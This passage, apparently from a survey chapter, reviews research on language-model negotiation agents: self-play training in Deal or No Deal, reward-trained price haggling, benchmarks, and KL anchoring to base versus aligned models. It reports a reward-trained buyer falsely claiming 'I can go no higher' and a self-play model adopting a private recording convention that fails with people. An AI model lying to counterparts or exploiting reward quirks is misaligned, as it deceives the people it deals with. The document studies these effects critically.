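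This changes the case for self-play. The Diplomacy agent DORA began with random moves, so nothing tied it to human conventions, whereas two copies of a language model can already write English and recognize an offer. The same model can also negotiate over a car, a salary or a pile of books, while the Craigslist agents needed new rules for each kind of negotiation. FDHC and Cicero used language models only for parts of the task, such as suggesting offers or wording messages. Other researchers have had the model do all the bargaining and trained it on the results.

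### GPT-3.5 trained on its own games

An early test came from Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Deal or No Deal and changed the reward to vary how far the players' interests conflict. If a player's own items are worth X points and the partner's items are worth Y points to the partner, the player receives

X + wY.

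Setting w = 0 gives the ordinary game, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With w = 1 the game is cooperative, because both players receive the same total, and with w = −1 it is zero-sum. An 8–6 division gives the players 8 and 6 in the ordinary game, 14 each in the cooperative game, and 2 and −2 in the zero-sum game.

The model received the rules but no examples of human negotiations. Each round of training had four steps:

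1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
2. The program calculates the average score.
3. It keeps the dialogues of players who scored above the average.
4. It trains the model to reproduce those dialogues.

The method is behavioral cloning, except that the model imitates its own better games instead of people's. The researchers ran ten rounds and collected 1,175 dialogues between people and different versions of the model. Participants earned 10 cents per game, plus 20 cents per point in the ordinary game, so a bad deal reduced their pay.

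| | Ordinary game, before | Ordinary game, after | Cooperative game, before | Cooperative game, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Deals with a copy | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Deals with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Failed games count as zero. The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 before the last round, but the deal rates are from the last round.

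In the ordinary game, the trained model did about as well as Lewis and colleagues' imitation policy, which learned from thousands of human dialogues. But that policy's partners had less reason to bargain hard, because they earned a bonus only for a perfect score.

Most of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. The untrained model often invented items, contradicted itself or entered a division that didn't match the conversation. In ordinary games between copies of the model, GPT-4, used as a judge, found such faults in 27% of messages before training and 6% afterward. Dividing the scores in games with people by the deal rates gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. Liao and colleagues also found that more rounds of training went with higher scores across all ordinary games with people (a correlation of 0.29), but not among the games that ended in a deal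 (−0.04).

They conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and reach valid agreements, but not to negotiate strategically. Even after training, only 49% of ordinary games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. An owner still benefits from an agent that closes deals, but we can't tell much from this result about whether a language model knows which offers people will refuse. The copies' behavior with each other was a poor guide to what people would accept, since they agreed with each other in 96.4% of games and with people in 76.5%. Some of that gap comes from people's mistakes, such as not reading long messages to the end.

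After training on 300 human dialogues from Lewis and colleagues' collection, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people, almost as much as after ten rounds of self-play. Adding two rounds of self-play to the human data raised the score to 5.7. When games between copies of GPT-4 replaced the human dialogues, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 after two rounds of self-play, then fell to 3.6 after the third. Human data and self-play therefore seem to complement each other, though the exact differences may be due to chance.

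### A private code in the zero-sum game

In the zero-sum version, the trained model entered the items its partner should take instead of its own when it privately recorded the deal at the end of a game. Two copies that both do this still produce matching entries, so the game counts as a deal. One might have expected the human prior to prevent this error.

With a person, the same habit makes the deal fail. Suppose the two agree that the person gets three books and the model gets two hats. The person enters three books, but the model also enters three books instead of two hats, so the entries conflict. In a preliminary test with people, about 95% of the games ended without an agreement.

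The habit is an arbitrary convention, and the model adopted it within ten rounds despite having been trained on human text. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of successful games. If only a few games earn a positive reward, the model learns to copy whatever happened in them.

The low deal rate doesn't by itself show bad play. Both players score zero without a deal, and any deal that gives one a positive score gives the other an equally negative one, so a careful player can always refuse. But the model also failed to improve against GPT-4. The minimax guarantee doesn't apply to this training method, because it covers only algorithms that approach an equilibrium, and copying one's own above-average games doesn't do that.

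### A buyer trained on price alone

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, from April 2026, describes training that did change how a model bargains. A reward is verifiable if a program can calculate it without anyone judging the conversation. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a language model from Alibaba, and the seller was another copy that didn't learn. A program intercepted any seller message that went below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes.

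If the buyer has a budget B, the seller has a cost C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|.

The buyer gets a reward of 0 if there is no deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the format. In some negotiations the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget. Every deal then has a negative reward, so the buyer learns to walk away.

One test item was a cologne listed at $70, with a buyer's budget of $56 and a seller's cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid $56, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and bought the cologne for $30, for a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79.

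The buyer reached this style in stages over 60 training updates, each based on 512 negotiations. During the first 12, it learned to open lower and lower. Its offers then became so low that sellers walked away, and the deal rate dropped. From about the 20th update, it opened slightly higher and closed more deals. After the 30th, its opening offers fell again, but the conversations grew longer and the deal rate stayed near 90%. The researchers attribute this to better persuasion.

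The table shows results on 128 products that were not used in training, with the original Qwen model as the seller.

| Buyer | Deals | Buyer's share of the surplus per deal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73% | 24% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |

The trained buyer may partly have learned the weaknesses of one particular seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller. The 75% deal rate mentioned earlier comes from this test, in which GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91% of deals.

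All the sellers were language models, so nobody knows whether people would accept these offers. The trained buyer left the Qwen seller 16% of the surplus, and most people in the ultimatum game refuse offers of 20% or less. A human seller couldn't calculate this share without knowing the buyer's budget, but might well be annoyed by an offer of $10 for a $70 cologne. The reward also doesn't penalize false statements, and the buyer said "I can go no higher" of its $30 offer when it could have paid $26 more.

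### Fluency is not bargaining skill

Language models often reach agreements without getting good terms. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated partner whose limit, urgency and decision rules the researchers knew. Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations. The strongest models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much of the surplus they got.

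Because the researchers controlled the partner, they could also test why a model did poorly. They gave the model the correct probabilities for its partner's type, or told it the type, and measured how much its payoff changed. If it still bargained badly when it knew the partner's limit, the problem was how it used the information, not how it inferred the partner's type. This is harder to establish when the partner is another language model, because the partner's limits and habits are unclear.

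Simple calculation can beat a language model when only the price matters. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), programs negotiated freight prices in a simulated market. One of the two strongest programs fits a line through its partner's past offers to predict what the partner will accept, estimates the chance of acceptance at each price, and proposes the price with the highest expected value. The other learned to imitate the first program's offers. Across 36 comparisons with these two programs, nine language models did significantly worse in 32 and significantly better in none.

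The language models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. One of the tested models closed almost no deals because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit.

The same tournament showed a weakness in training with one partner at a time. A carrier program trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations found a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market. When customers were scarce, this fell to 16%, because shippers could choose a cheaper carrier. An offer that is acceptable by itself may still lose to a better one, just as a used-car buyer can visit another seller. Neither study included people.

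### Does reward training wear away the prior?

An agent can keep writing plain English after reward training, even without a penalty for drifting from it. When Lewis and colleagues trained both copies of their agent, the language drifted, but the Qwen buyer's did not, even with a KL penalty of zero. The buyer's partner stayed fixed during training, so the buyer had to keep writing messages that an ordinary language model would understand.

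Liao and colleagues let both copies change and used no penalty, and their model could still talk with people. In the ordinary game, though, its dialogues became shorter and its vocabulary shrank. The researchers suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the language to drift, or that larger models drift less easily. Another possibility they raise is that a language model has learned from so many different writers that playing against a copy is more like playing against a varied population. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

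Training a language model for reward changes its bargaining behavior more than its language. When Hua and colleagues trained small models this way, the share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" rose from 3% to 23% in Craigslist negotiations and from 2% to 43% in one version trained for job negotiations. The models also rejected more offers but generally stayed courteous. An agent can therefore sound as human as before while making demands that few people would make.

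### Is the original model a good anchor?

Developers often add a KL penalty that keeps a model close to its original version during reward training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gives the resulting policy, which has the same form as piKL's, with the original model as the anchor policy, the reward in place of the action's value, and a weight β in place of lambda. Whether the penalty keeps an agent close to human play therefore depends on how well the original model predicts people.

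Most chatbots are poor candidates for the human prior. A base model has only learned to predict text, but developers usually train it further to give answers that human raters approve of, which produces an aligned model. Suppose people refuse an offer of $200 out of $1,000 in 60% of cases, and the base model predicts this correctly. If raters score accepting one point higher than refusing and β is 0.5, the odds of accepting rise by a factor of exp(1 / 0.5), or 7.4. The aligned model then refuses only 17% of the time.

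Shapira and colleagues tested whether this happens by comparing 120 base models with their aligned versions on 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and two repeated games. For each decision, they gave the model the conversation so far and recorded the probability of the word "accept" compared with "reject", or the equivalent. They then measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did.

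| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of repeated game | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |

The aligned models predicted people's behavior better before the players had any history with each other. Once people could react to earlier offers, the base models were much better predictors. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people then retaliate and return favors in ways that raters wouldn't endorse. Telling the aligned models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly or emotionally, didn't make them as accurate as the base models.

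These results favor a base model as the anchor for haggling, but they don't show that its predictions are accurate enough to set prices. Correlation measures only whether the probabilities rise and fall with people's decisions. Predictions of 90%, 80% and 70% correlate perfectly with true acceptance rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, but a seller who relied on them would ask for too much. The people in the study were also playing against language models, mostly without knowing it.

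A penalty on the model's words has another drawback, because it covers both the offer and how the model phrases it. The total divergence can be split into two parts:

KL(messages) = KL(offers) + average KL(wording, given the offer).

The penalty gives both parts the same weight, so a designer can't use it to keep the offers human-like while leaving the wording free. A separate penalty on the offers alone would be closer to the anchor in piKL.

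The penalty also affects only the agent. If its practice partner is an aligned model that rarely rejects offers, the agent will still learn to expect acceptance, as in the earlier $10 example. None of these studies trained an agent with a base model as its anchor and then tested it on people.

### Do models refuse what people refuse?

In the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made generous offers, which other language models usually accepted. No people received these offers. When people played each other, they tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The two models sometimes offered up to five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. They also gave away chips early that they could have used for better trades later.

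People would probably accept such generous offers too. Using these models as practice partners is a greater problem, because they accept most offers while people often refuse. In both this study and Liao and colleagues' study of Deal or No Deal, participants earned real money from what they gained, and language models agreed with each other more often than people agreed to deals. But the models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

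The player's role also matters. In the bargaining games of *GLEE* (2024), a collection of economic games from which Shapira and colleagues took much of their data, people earned significantly more than language models when they made the first offer, but considerably less when they responded to it. One possible reason is that people give up money to reject offers they dislike, a behavior that a simulated responder needs to reproduce.

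Newer models still agree with each other almost every time. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from three companies held 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and reached a deal in 98.9% of them. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did.

The split of the surplus depended on which company had made the model. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer received 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Such large differences suggest that what a model treats as a normal deal depends on its developer's choices as well as its training text. The instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu varied how patient the prompt said each side was, and this explained 90% of the variation in the split that they could attribute to their experimental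 design.

Tests with people are rare. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated with language-model agents as part of a course. They reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 completed sessions in which they were selling to the agent, and in 92.7% of 55 sessions about a job offer. People will make deals with a language model, at least in a classroom where refusing has no real consequences. A high deal rate can also mean that the agent gave in easily, as GPT-4 did when it sold the Honda.

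Simulated partners can still reduce the number of human tests a designer needs. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest running many negotiations between programs and using a smaller sample that includes people to correct the simulation. Suppose a language model predicts that 80% of buyers will accept a price of $12,900 for the Honda, but in tests at several prices people accept 15 percentage points less often than it predicts. The corrected estimate is 65%. The correction is reliable only for offers similar to those in the tests, so a designer who wants the agent to try unusual demands has to test some of them on people first.
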